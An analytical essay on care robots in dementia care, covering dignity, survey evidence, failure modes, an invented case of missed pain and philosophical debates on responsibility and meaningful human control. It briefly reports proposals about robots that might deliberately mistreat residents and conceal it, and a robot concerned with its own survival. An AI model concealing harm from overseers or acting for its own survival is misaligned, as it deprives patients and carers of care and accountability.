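Human contact is not always welcome. Felber and colleagues argue that for the most private tasks, a robot could protect a person's dignity better than a carer. They mean social dignity, which depends on how other people treat us, rather than the worth that every human being has regardless. Social dignity includes self-respect, which depends partly on being alone when we use the toilet, wash or dress. Help from a machine might feel more like using a tool than being exposed to someone.

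Felber and colleagues would hand only these tasks to robots. They think people should mostly still do medical examinations and help with eating and hair care, because contact is part of the value of these activities. Under their rule, a carer would still feed the man in the Spanish hospital, who valued being fed partly for the company. They also expect carers to face less sexual harassment during intimate care and to have more time for conversation.

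The hope that robots will free carers' time repeats the double-benefit argument and also lacks evidence. Most of the robots in this field, including PARO and Pepper, cannot help anyone use the toilet. Felber and colleagues are recommending what engineers should build.

In June 2020, Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 1,273 American adults to imagine living in a nursing home (*The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, 2023). Half read about a human carer and half about a robot. Everyone imagined being helped with personal hygiene and being brought a glass of water, and rated how comfortable they would feel from 0 to 6.

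| Imagined task | Human carer | Robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass of water | 4.84 | 4.06 | 0.78 |
| Personal hygiene | 3.93 | 3.37 | 0.56 |

On average, people preferred a human carer to a robot for both tasks, but less strongly for personal hygiene. Schönmann and colleagues had expected the reverse. The result fits the idea that embarrassment weakens the preference for a human carer.

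Unlike the other participants, the 114 who said they needed nursing care were about as comfortable with the robot as with the human in both situations. Healthy people do much of the arguing about care robots, and they may misjudge what they would mind if they needed help every day.

The survey does not establish that people who need care prefer robots. Only 57 of those who needed care imagined a robot and 57 a human, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. About three-quarters of these 114 people were men. For personal hygiene, the effect of needing care on people's reaction to the robot was also no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed that reaction to vary with age and sex. In an earlier study that they cite, people who rated their own health as "not good" preferred a human carer.

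People with advanced dementia could hardly have completed this online questionnaire, and they might react quite differently. Someone who no longer understands what a machine with arms for washing people is for could be terrified by it, and the machine could not talk her through the wash as a familiar carer might. Others may be so ashamed or frightened when a stranger undresses them that a machine would upset them less. Staff could not decide which is better for a particular resident from the survey or the idea of social dignity, so they would have to watch how she reacts, as they do with the seal.

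A resident who chooses a machine to help her use the toilet may still want human company during the day. Carers also check for bruises and sores, and hear how she slept, while they wash and dress her. If the home lets a machine take over, it should add a visit at another time to the rota, so that a busy manager can't drop the visit without crossing it out.

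## How responsibility is lost when a care robot fails

When carers visit a resident less because a robot keeps her company, they depend more on the robot to detect when something is wrong. An ordinary technical failure can prevent it from doing so, and afterwards it may be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for what happened.

### What goes wrong

Speech recognition is an obvious weakness. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested a prototype that leads quizzes and conversations to keep people mentally active. It used a small tabletop robot called Misty, a tablet and Google's speech recognition. Five people with mild to moderate dementia and three dementia professionals each spent about 20 minutes with it. With the professionals, speech recognition failed on 4 to 37 per cent of responses, and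 Misty asked them to repeat themselves. With four of the people with dementia, it failed on 44 to 100 per cent. The researchers give no figure for the fifth, a woman who had taught computing. The software understood her well, so her failure rate was probably the lowest of the five.

The people with dementia often spoke quietly, mumbled or paused to find a word, and the software treated a long pause as the end of the answer. One 87-year-old man was often still trying to speak when the robot carried on. His carer was in the room and reminded him to speak up, but Akinrintoyo and Salomons want the finished system to run in people's homes without a carer having to operate it.

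The robot also marked some right answers wrong. The researchers' percentages imply that the people with dementia gave 18 correct answers, but the robot accepted 13. For example, it recognised the Palace of Westminster only by its official name, so it marked "Parliament" as a mistake. This does little harm in a quiz, but it could do a great deal if the robot missed "my chest hurts". When Misty asked someone to repeat an answer, anyone in the room could tell that something had gone wrong, but they would have no such sign if a robot guessed what the person meant and carried on.

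Robots that run on a language model can fail in other ways. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) describes a study in which older Swedish adults talked to a robot using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The robot often interrupted them, repeated itself, and gave incoherent or outdated replies. In another study, the software could not confidently interpret 47 per cent of the logged inputs, so it gave a safe reply instead. A language model can also reduce failures. A robot on a geriatric day unit misunderstood patients less often once it had one.

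Newer models probably write better replies than GPT-3.5, but any language model can invent an answer. If a resident asks whether she has taken her tablets, the robot may say "yes" without any basis in her records. She and any carer who overhears may well believe it.

A robot's misreading of someone's mood is harder to notice than a misheard word. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021), in *Somebody That I Used to Know*, cite research on face-analysis software that was fairly accurate with older adults without dementia and much less accurate with those who had it. They warn that such a system may not alert carers to agitation until harm has happened. It may also raise so many false alarms that carers stop reacting to them. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real distress.

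A robot's correct reading of distress helps only if it reaches a person. The robot has to detect the distress and send an alert, the network has to deliver the alert, and a carer has to be free to respond. If each of these four steps works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, nearly one in five calls for help goes unanswered.

### An invented case

In this invented case, Mrs Dunn is 88, lives in a care home and has advanced dementia. She says only a few words a day. A talking robot beside her bed estimates her mood from her face and voice, plays music and talks gently to soothe her, and alerts staff if it detects distress. Over two months, its software has adjusted to her by repeating whatever it was doing before she went quiet.

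Mrs Dunn develops an abscess under a tooth. Some people with dementia shout when they are in pain, but she goes still and silent. The software classifies her as calm, so the robot plays her favourite songs and sends no alert. The home's manager has recently cut night checks from every hour to every three hours for residents whose robots report them as calm. Her daughter sees "calm" on the family app and puts off a visit. On the fourth morning, a carer washing Mrs Dunn's face notices the swelling.

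The robot's maker had trained the mood software on data from older people without dementia, and mentioned this only in a technical annex. Another company supplied the language model, and its latest update had made the model's replies more soothing and less likely to include questions about pain.

| | What they knew | What they could have done | Their task | What they can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
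| Maker | It had not tested the mood software on people with advanced dementia | Test it on them, or warn buyers plainly | Make a robot that suits the people it is for | Why the software classified her as calm, if the data still exist |
| Model supplier | The update had changed the model's replies; nothing about Mrs Dunn | Tell the maker what had changed | Supply a model that works as described | How the two versions differ |
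| Care provider | She could not report pain, and staff were checking her less often | Keep the hourly checks; ask how the maker had tested the robot | Keep residents safe and employ enough staff | Why a mood reading replaced checks |
| Paid carer | She was quieter than usual and leaving her food | Look in her mouth; call a nurse | Look after her during the shift | What she saw and did |
| Daughter | Her mother goes quiet when something hurts | Tell the staff this; visit sooner | None that the home had given her | How her mother used to show pain |

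None of them knew that Mrs Dunn was in pain, but between them they knew enough to find out. Before cutting the checks, the manager could have learned from the daughter that silence was a bad sign, and from the maker that the mood software had not been tested on people like Mrs Dunn, but she asked neither of them.

### Many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say how much of it each is responsible for. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights to alert the captain.

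In Mrs Dunn's case, the care provider bears the largest share of the responsibility, because it let a mood reading replace checks on a woman who could not say she was in pain. The maker comes next, because it sold the robot for use with people on whom it had not tested the software. The model supplier's share is small, although it should have told the maker about the update. The daughter did nothing wrong by trusting the app the home had given her.

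These shares of responsibility are easy to assign because the case is invented and all the facts are available. In a real home, each party would know only some of the facts and would have a true excuse for placing responsibility on someone else. The maker could cite its annex, the manager the maker's sales material, and the carer the rota. Mrs Dunn's daughter could speak to all three and still not learn why nobody had looked in her mother's mouth.

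### Whether anyone had enough control

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that with some machines there may be nobody to blame. He held that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the user through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If a man burns his house down while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

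If a machine keeps learning after it is sold, no manual can describe in advance what it will do. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and its designer cannot simply read what it has learned. Matthias imagined an improved version of Aibo, Sony's robotic dog, that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program it to gallop, and the parents did not ask it to. If nobody had enough control over the machine to take responsibility for what it did, there is a responsibility gap, and blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

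Mrs Dunn's robot had also learned, without being taught, to repeat whatever made her quiet. Kubota and colleagues add that a personalised robot may learn from people who want different things. They describe someone with dementia who enjoys baking, a carer who does not want her to use the oven, and a clinician who advises against desserts. If the robot did something harmful after a few months with all three, it could be very hard to tell whose wishes had led to it.

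Several philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, reply that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible leave no such gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car at that moment, but he knew the risk and chose to drive, so he is responsible. By the same reasoning, people who take a risk with a machine that they knew about, or should have known about, are responsible for the result even if they could not predict what the machine would do.

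This reply holds in Mrs Dunn's case. Anyone who sells or buys a mood detector for people who barely speak should expect it to miss pain sometimes, even though nobody could have predicted that her robot would mistake the pain of an abscess for calm on a particular night.

Matthias also assumed that society could not do without learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration and traffic control, two of his examples, but the home could have managed without a robot beside Mrs Dunn's bed. It could also have kept the hourly checks alongside the robot. The manager fully controlled how often staff checked on her, whatever the robot had learned.

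The comparison with the driver helps less in deciding whom to hold responsible. He knew about his epilepsy, decided to drive and was at the wheel, whereas in the home the maker knew about the testing, the manager made the decision and the carer was on duty. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the user as the most obvious culprit, citing a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. It is unclear who counts as the user in a care home. Mrs Dunn and the carer both use the robot in some sense, but neither chose it. The manager is most like the commander, because she put the robot in the room and relied on it.

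According to the chapter, a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. For example, a robot might harm someone in a completely new way even though the maker had tested it thoroughly and the home had kept up its usual checks. The failures described above are different because researchers have already published accounts of them, which a maker or care provider could look up.

The chapter also argues that a gap would not necessarily matter. One purpose of blame is to prevent a repeat, and a programmer may be able to do that by fixing the fault without punishing anyone. Another is to show that the victim mattered, which people can also do in other ways, such as holding a funeral. But a programmer cannot fix a fault that nobody has reported, and Mrs Dunn's daughter would still want someone to explain why her mother was in pain for three days. Insurance can spread the cost of such accidents,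 as Matthias noted, but the home still owes her that explanation, even if nobody deserves blame.

According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias later said that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple. This is partly a different problem, because a large company may understand its software well enough to be responsible for a harm and still be powerful enough to avoid answering for it.

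### Blame for the nearest carer

An inquiry into Mrs Dunn's abscess would probably start with the carer on duty. Her initials are on the care notes and she works in the building, while the engineers who chose the training data work for another company, perhaps in another country. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Kubota and colleagues explain that in the moral version, a person takes the blame for harm caused by an automated system she had little control over.

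The carer could not change the rota, the number of residents in her care or what the software counted as distress, but she could have asked herself why Mrs Dunn was leaving her food. If she noticed this and did nothing, she deserves some of the blame. But if the home dismisses her and changes nothing else, the next carer will have the same robot and rota, and may well miss a similar abscess.

Some carers already expect to take the blame when a robot fails. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, one participant asked who would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient, and added, "The nurse?" Another asked whether the manufacturer, the hospital, the therapist or the programmer would be liable if a robot hurt a child. Some participants also thought that caregivers should always be responsible for decisions affecting patients'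 health. If carers accept this responsibility but cannot check or overrule the robot, they are agreeing to take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

Kubota and colleagues want to protect users from misplaced blame. They describe a growing movement for "responsible robotics", which places responsibility on researchers and developers. An organisation has to identify the ethical problems its robot could cause and appoint people to resolve them. In Mrs Dunn's case, this would rightly hold the maker responsible for the untested software. It would do much less about the reduced checks, which the maker might never hear about, so the care provider would also need to appoint someone to deal with such problems.

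### Patients who cannot complain

The person harmed by a product or service is usually the one who complains, describes what happened and keeps asking until she gets an answer. Mrs Dunn cannot do any of this. Kubota and colleagues point out that dementia gradually makes it harder for people to avoid, prevent and report deception, and the same must be true of mistakes and neglect. A carer or a robot cannot find out what is wrong simply by asking, either. Cooney, Pashami and colleagues (2020) write in *Avoiding Improper Treatment of Persons with Dementia by Care Robots* that a person with dementia may not remember, may not know, or may be unable to say.

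People may mistake the signs of another problem for symptoms of dementia. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a person who receives anxiety medicine for agitation caused by arthritis. The medicine may calm her for a while, as a soothing robot might, but she still needs a painkiller.

The written record may make matters worse, because the fullest account of Mrs Dunn's nights is the robot's own log, which records her as "calm" throughout. The log contains only estimates from the software that failed, yet it is the main evidence that nothing went wrong. An investigator who trusted it would conclude that she had been comfortable until the swelling appeared. A resident in early dementia might have told her daughter the next day that her tooth had hurt all night, but Mrs Dunn cannot contradict the log.

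Mrs Dunn has a daughter who can ask questions, but a resident without visitors might recover or die without anyone connecting her pain with the robot. Missed pain is probably even less likely to be discovered in terminal care, because staff expect a dying person to become quiet and stop eating, and so would have little reason to suspect toothache.

A robot can also help carers learn that someone is in pain. Cooney and colleagues mention an older person who told a small robot about their arthritis. Carers could then do something about it, but this relied on the person still being able to describe the problem and on the carers being close enough to hear.

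### What is known about real failures

Nobody can say how often care robots fail in these ways, partly because researchers rarely publish the figures. Qiu and colleagues found that few studies of robots with language models report how often the robot failed or nearly failed, how often it called a human, or when a carer should have stepped in. They praise the study with the 47 per cent figure for its openness. Many of the studies they reviewed lasted a single session, and some tested the robot on healthy adults instead of its intended users. Such studies could easily miss a failure like that of Mrs Dunn's robot, which took two months to develop.

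Because these patients find it hard to complain, a low number of incident reports would be weak evidence that the robots are safe. Staff would have to look for failures by comparing the robot's readings with their own observations.

In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on social robots in the care of older people. They list the erosion of responsibility as a hazard for society and say it is still unsettled who bears responsibility for a robot's actions. For example, they say residents could face very high costs if a robot damages property and the law does not make designers, sellers or care homes responsible.

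The review cannot show how often responsibility has actually been lost. Leineweber and colleagues described the arguments without assessing the quality of the publications, and they warn that much of the debate consists of speculative hopes and fears. An argument in the review may therefore be good even if no one has seen the harm it describes. The literature search, in February and March 2023, also came before most of the research on robots with language models.

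### Reports, audits and deterrents

As remedies, Cooney and colleagues proposed giving robots a better model of why people become distressed and introducing accountability measures. The model would be a causal network, a diagram that links causes such as arthritis to needs such as pain relief, and those needs to behaviour such as agitation. A robot would use it to look for the cause of someone's distress. It would start with open questions, ask more specific ones if there were signs of a problem, and deal with the most urgent possibilities first.

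This might help someone who can still say how she feels, but it would do little for Mrs Dunn, who barely speaks and became quieter when she was in pain. In their demonstration, the researchers used a simple list of words to infer a person's emotions. They suggest adding facial expressions, body heat or brainwaves, but face-analysis software is less accurate for people with dementia.

The accountability measures are reports, audits and deterrents. Cooney and colleagues were concerned with robots that might deliberately mistreat people and conceal it, which is far more speculative than the ordinary errors described above. Some of the measures would also help with ordinary errors. For example, suppliers would have to declare which tests they had done and tell carers and patients about relevant concerns. If the maker had plainly warned that it had not tested the mood software on people with advanced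 dementia, Mrs Dunn's manager might not have cut the checks.

Independent systems would occasionally audit what the robot did, so its log would no longer be the only evidence. They would need to detect distress differently, because a second camera with the same face-analysis software would probably make the same mistake. A nurse who assessed Mrs Dunn for pain once a day would have been a better check.

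Cooney and colleagues would keep the reports on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard for any one party to alter secretly. This would help stop a maker or a care home from rewriting the log after an accident, but it would also preserve any errors in the log, such as the false statement that Mrs Dunn was calm.

The deterrents include banning algorithms that could cause harm and limiting how much a robot can learn, so that courts could more easily hold companies responsible for what it does. A much worse suggestion comes from Cooney and colleagues, who think that a humanlike robot concerned with its own survival might serve a patient more faithfully if its software were to be erased when she died. Even if such a robot existed, erasing the software would destroy important evidence about any death in which the robot might have played a part.

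An investigator would want to run the same software on the same recordings to see whether it made the mistake again. That requires the version in use at the time, because commercial language models can behave differently from one version to the next, as Qiu and colleagues note. They ask researchers to document the model version, the instructions given to it and the sources it used. A care home's contract could require the robot's maker to document the same details and to keep the old version after an update, since the software that missed the pain may otherwise be gone by the time someone notices a swelling.

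## The argument that a human must remain responsible

Writers on care robots often insist that a human must remain responsible for what the robot does. They less often explain why, or which human they mean. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a person depends on others for care, someone must answer for that care.
2. Answering for care requires the ability to understand the reasons for and against an action, to be a fair target of blame, and to make amends.
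3. No present robot can do any of these things.
4. So a human must answer for care that involves a robot.

"Must" here means "ought to". Under this argument, a care provider ought to find someone who can answer for a robot before putting it in a patient's room, and should not put it there if there is no such person. The argument does not show that somebody is always to blame when a robot does harm, so it does not rule out responsibility gaps.

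The conclusion also does not account for organisations, which can apologise and pay compensation although they are not human beings. A company that runs care homes can do these things only through people, such as the director who signs the letter and the manager who meets the family. If nobody at the company could explain the decision, its apology would mean little. The conclusion therefore holds as long as "a human" can include several people acting for an organisation.

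### Whether the premises hold

Premise 1, that someone must answer for a dependent person's care, is strongest for patients who can do least for themselves. People receiving care tend to have the least influence over which technologies are used in it, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Care Autonomy and Technology Workshop Report* (2024), and some cannot choose or contest them at all.

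Someone is responsible even for giving a resident a soft toy. If she choked on its glass eye, her family would rightly ask who had given her the toy. They would have more questions about a robot that talks to her and decides when to call a nurse.

Caritative caring theory, developed by the Finnish nursing scholar Katie Eriksson and named after the Latin *caritas* (love or charity), gives a more demanding reason for the same premise. Eriksson sees caring as a compassionate response to another person's suffering, so someone can complete every task on the care plan and still fail to care. Her theory has seven ethical categories: human dignity, the care relationship, invitation (welcoming the patient into that relationship), responsibility, virtue, obligation, and ethical freedom (the carer's freedom to judge what would be good for this patient now).

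Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, compare robots with these categories and conclude that a robot can support good care but cannot care in Eriksson's sense. It can follow a rule about privacy, for example, without recognising the person the rule protects. Andtfolk and Estman leave responsibility with carers, designers and institutions.

This will not persuade someone who thinks that care simply means meeting needs. If caring means responding with compassion, present robots fail more or less by definition, but such a person can reject that definition. Premise 1 doesn't depend on it, because a patient's dependence is reason enough for someone to answer for her care. Eriksson's theory is more useful for working out what a good account of that care would include. A carer who says only that she followed the protocol has not fully explained herself, because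 she was free to judge that this patient needed something else.

An agent can have some of the abilities in premise 2 without the others. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) distinguishes being answerable, meaning that others can fairly demand an explanation, from being accountable, meaning that one deserves serious praise or blame. In his example, a nurse and a patient have both contributed to another patient's injury. If the nurse says only that he has no idea how it happened, he probably still deserves blame. If he adds that he did not mean it and is sorry, he may deserve less. The patient says she enjoys hurting people, which explains what she did but does not appeal to any standard that others could accept.

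On this account, people first owe an explanation, and whether they deserve blame depends partly on how good it is. Amends can also be divided, since insurance can pay for a broken hip but someone still has to apologise for the fall and try to prevent the next one. Premise 2 does not require remorse. A carer who shrugs off a justified complaint can still fairly be blamed, because she is able to understand it and change.

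Premise 3, that present robots can do none of this, needs more care than it did a few years ago. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argued that a self-driving car can pursue a goal, obey rules and defer to a person who can stop it, but lacks what he calls responsible agency, the ability to understand criticism of its conduct and to defend or change that conduct. One of his reasons was that a car cannot discuss why it acted as it did. A robot with a language model can at least appear to do so. For example, it can give a resident's daughter a reason for playing music all night, agree that it should have called someone, and apologise.

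Kropf thinks people can meaningfully demand explanations from care robots, so he would reject premise 3 as it stands. But he says an explanation has to be sincere, and current robots can only approximate sincerity in a minimal sense, so the daughter would not get much of what she wanted. A language model can produce a plausible reason for the music that has nothing to do with why the robot played it. Someone has to check the reason against the robot's records before the daughter can rely on it, and that person is then the one who answers her.

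A robot is even less able to take blame or make amends. Kimani describes social robots as imitating responsiveness while being unaffected by anything the patient does. The robot loses nothing by apologizing, and it may play the same music tomorrow unless someone changes its settings. The daughter can protect her mother by having it switched off, but that does not hold the robot accountable.

A more accurate premise 3 would be that present robots can offer explanations, which people have to check, but cannot be fairly blamed or make amends by themselves. The conclusion still follows because premise 2 requires all three abilities.

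### Whether a robot acts alone

Nyholm argues that people worry too much about responsibility gaps because they picture robots acting independently. He compares a robot to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible because the adult starts the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary. People likewise start, supervise and manage what robots do. Like the philosophers who reply to Matthias, Nyholm does not think a robot's unpredictability excuses the people overseeing it.

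It is harder to say which human is responsible. Nyholm contrasts two crashes in 2016. Google accepted some responsibility when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus, but after a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks the answer depends largely on who is really supervising the car, and he suggests five questions for finding out. The table applies them to a talking robot in a care home and gives the answers one would usually expect.

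| Nyholm's question | Likely answer in a care home |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the robot? | The manager; also the maker, if it monitors its robots remotely |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The paid carer on duty, if someone has shown her how |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The maker's for how it talks, the manager's for its settings |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The paid carer and visiting relatives |
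| Who understands broadly how it works? | The maker |

No one person appears in every row. The questions help identify whom to ask about the robot, but Nyholm leaves open how to divide the responsibility. He adds that ownership and a person's role matter as well as direct control. This suggests holding the care provider responsible, since it usually owns or rents the robot and has taken on the resident's care.

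*The retribution-gap and responsibility-loci related to robots*, a reply to Nyholm, concentrates on cases where several people are involved without obviously collaborating. Care robots fit this description well, since the engineer who sends out an update and the carer who charges the battery have probably never met, and it would be odd to call them a team. But if the robot is simply a tool, each of them is still responsible for her own part in making, maintaining or using it. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, likewise observe that a robot can act only together with the people who deploy and maintain it.

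Nyholm was writing about cars and military robots, and he suggests that someone who wants a robotic friend or lover might want it to be much more independent than these. A companion robot that starts conversations and adapts to one resident has some of this independence, but the care home still gives it to the resident for a purpose and can take it away. His argument still applies if someone at the home actually supervises the robot, but a carer who has a dozen other residents to look after may supervise it in name only.

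### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control before anyone had a detailed theory of it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing. They think the idea matters wherever life or physical integrity is at stake, including in health care.

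Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One way to test this is to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got new pictures right only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

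In the invented case of Mrs Dunn, the mood software failed in the same way because it tracked whether she was quiet rather than whether she was comfortable. To meet the tracking condition, it would have had to stop reporting "calm" when she was quiet but in pain.

No detector will be right every time, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a robot in health care should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. They add that changing the surroundings can help. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could have its own lane, and a care home could similarly restrict a robot that misses distress to a lounge where staff are always present.

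Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to see that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The same person must meet both conditions. A weapon's programmers may know its limits but leave decisions about its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this creates a responsibility gap. The same could happen between a robot's maker and the manager of a care home.

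To avoid this, they think that before using a system, people should check that it will let them do what they ought to do. Designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. Mrs Dunn's manager, for example, should have been able to find out, without hiring an engineer, how the maker had tested the robot.

A robot can be under meaningful human control and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. A manager who knowingly used robots to keep residents quiet so that she could employ fewer carers would also be in control, and clearly to blame, but the residents would be no better off for that.

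The theory also leaves open whose reasons a robot should track. The maker may want long conversations, the manager may want quiet nights, and the resident may want to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and treat the choice between them as a moral question. In care, the patient's reasons should normally come first, although a carer or relative may have to work out what they are. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also finds an ambiguity in current accounts and tries to resolve it so that designers can put the idea into practice.

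### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"A human must be responsible" may mean that some human must be responsible, that the carer at the bedside must be, or that a human must approve each of the robot's actions. The three premises support only the first of these. The responsible person could be a manager at head office or an engineer in another country, and more than one person could be responsible.

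The conclusion that the bedside carer must be responsible also depends on her understanding the robot's limits, having the authority to stop it, and having time to watch it. Sometimes all of this is true. A carer who sees that a robot is frightening a resident, and could easily remove it, is responsible if she leaves it there. But being nearest to the robot does not by itself give a carer the knowledge, authority or time.

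The claim that a human must approve each action needs a different assumption, that people can be responsible only for what they decide at the time. But people ordinarily hold the driver with epilepsy responsible because he chose to drive. Likewise, a manager who decides on Monday what a robot may talk about can be responsible for what it says on Thursday.

In the debate on weapons, some critics insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control does not always need to be that direct. They also deny that having a human in the loop is enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. There can still be good reasons to require human approval for some of a care robot's actions, such as reminding someone to take a powerful drug, but those reasons depend on how much harm a mistake could do,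 not on the argument about who can answer for care.

A robot manufacturer can benefit when people confuse these claims. It could add an "approve" button to its robot and then tell care homes that the carer is responsible for everything she approves, even if she has no means of judging it.

### Human carers also neglect and abuse people

Some critics will question why humans must remain responsible when they treat dependent people so badly. Some carers lose their tempers, ignore call bells or steal, whereas a robot will not hit a resident out of frustration. Leineweber and colleagues also report the argument that robots could reduce prejudice in care because they behave consistently whatever a person's age, race or gender. However, their review also reports the concern that voice-operated robots could discriminate against people with impaired hearing or speech.

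The best reply is that behaving well is different from being accountable for one's behaviour. An abusive carer can lose her job or go to prison, and her manager can explain how she came to be alone with the resident. If a robot would treat residents better during some task, the manager has a good reason to use it and should be able to state that reason.

The objection does show that human responsibility is no guarantee of good care. It would be wrong to reject a robot just because it cannot be held responsible for its errors when the alternative is a carer whom nobody checks. A home that requires an explanation for every robot error should also require one when staff leave a call bell unanswered.

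### A named person may have no control

A care home's policy can make the nurse in charge responsible for a robot. But if she cannot change the robot's settings or find out how it works, the policy only makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she had little control over.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding people responsible for systems they cannot control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Even a strict legal duty may achieve little if the person who has it lacks the training or experience to see the system's behaviour as her own responsibility.

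The argument therefore holds only in a more demanding form. The home has to choose someone who already has enough knowledge and authority, or give the person it chooses whatever they lack. If it can do neither, it has not met the condition for using the robot, even if it has put someone's name on a form.

### Who would carry the burden

Even when carers have some control, being responsible for a robot is extra work, and much of it is likely to fall on people who are paid little or nothing. In *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, Emmer De Albuquerque Green writes that care workers and family carers will be the ones who deploy these systems and see their benefits and harms. Care workers in a related Oxford project feared that more technology would bring heavier workloads, worse pay and unpaid hours of training.

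Families may have even less say. *Reframing Robots for Care* (Tanqueray, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, reviews 52 papers on robots in health care from a leading robotics conference between 2008 and 2023. Twenty studied health professionals, but only eight studied informal carers, the relatives and friends who provide care, usually without pay. Researchers still expected families to help set up the robots, set goals, monitor progress or join in rehabilitation exercises. The papers come from one conference and cover health care in general, so the pattern may not hold for dementia care.

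Some informal carers are children. Tanqueray also held discussion groups with 13 teenagers in the UK who were caring for a parent and, in some cases, siblings. Many liked the idea that a robot could keep watch while they did something else. They worried about privacy and price, and feared that money for robots would come out of the services they already used. They also pointed out that a robot in another part of the home might be too far away to notice a problem or help in time.

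If one of these teenagers is doing her homework while a robot monitors her mother, and the robot misses a fall, the teenager should not be held responsible just because she was the nearest person.

Defenders of the argument can correctly reply to this objection that it never required the nearest person to be responsible, but this will not stop care providers and public services from passing responsibility down to whoever is least able to refuse it. Tanqueray notes that professionals have training and protocols, whereas informal carers have no clear limits to their role and may not know when someone else should step in. An organisation that wants a paid carer to supervise a robot should provide training during working hours, time for the task and the right to stop using the robot. A family carer needs the same right, and someone to call who will take over. Without these conditions, responsibility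 should stay with the organisation that supplied the robot.

### Robots as legal persons

A more radical proposal would make the robot itself legally responsible. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the long-term legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no feelings and cannot go to prison. Nyholm quotes the philosopher David Gunkel, who thinks corporations are a good precedent for how morality and law might come to treat machines.

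In April 2018, more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law, medicine and ethics published an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood for robots. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do, and that no existing legal model would fit. Giving robots the status of human beings would give them human rights, while giving them the status of companies would require humans to represent and direct them. The Commission did not propose electronic personhood. In a resolution of October 2020, the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

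The comparison with companies supports the argument for human responsibility, because a court can question a company's directors. If a robot were a legal person with its own fund, the fund could compensate a resident's family, but the robot could not explain why its maker had sold it for use with people who barely speak. Makers might also use the robot's legal status to limit what they owed, so a family could win its case and find that the robot had very little money.

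The proposal to make robots legal persons addressed a real problem, since families may struggle to prove who was at fault when several companies were involved. The 2017 resolution also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options, and either could pay families without that proof and without making the robot a legal person.

### Robots as moral agents

Premise 3 is about present robots, so a future robot could make it false. Andtfolk and Estman would deny this, because they think only humans can have ethical freedom. Their main reason is that robots carry out programmed functions and depend on goals set by others. This is less convincing for robots that learn, since nobody writes a language model's replies in advance. Kropf is more open to change and expects future robots to explain themselves better, but he does not think this would necessarily make them fully responsible.

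It would be hard to tell whether a robot had become a moral agent. Software trained on millions of human apologies can produce a moving one whether or not it means it, so a good conversation with the robot would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the robot understood a criticism in one situation and acted on it in very different ones without anyone changing its software. Even that might not show that the robot could deserve blame.

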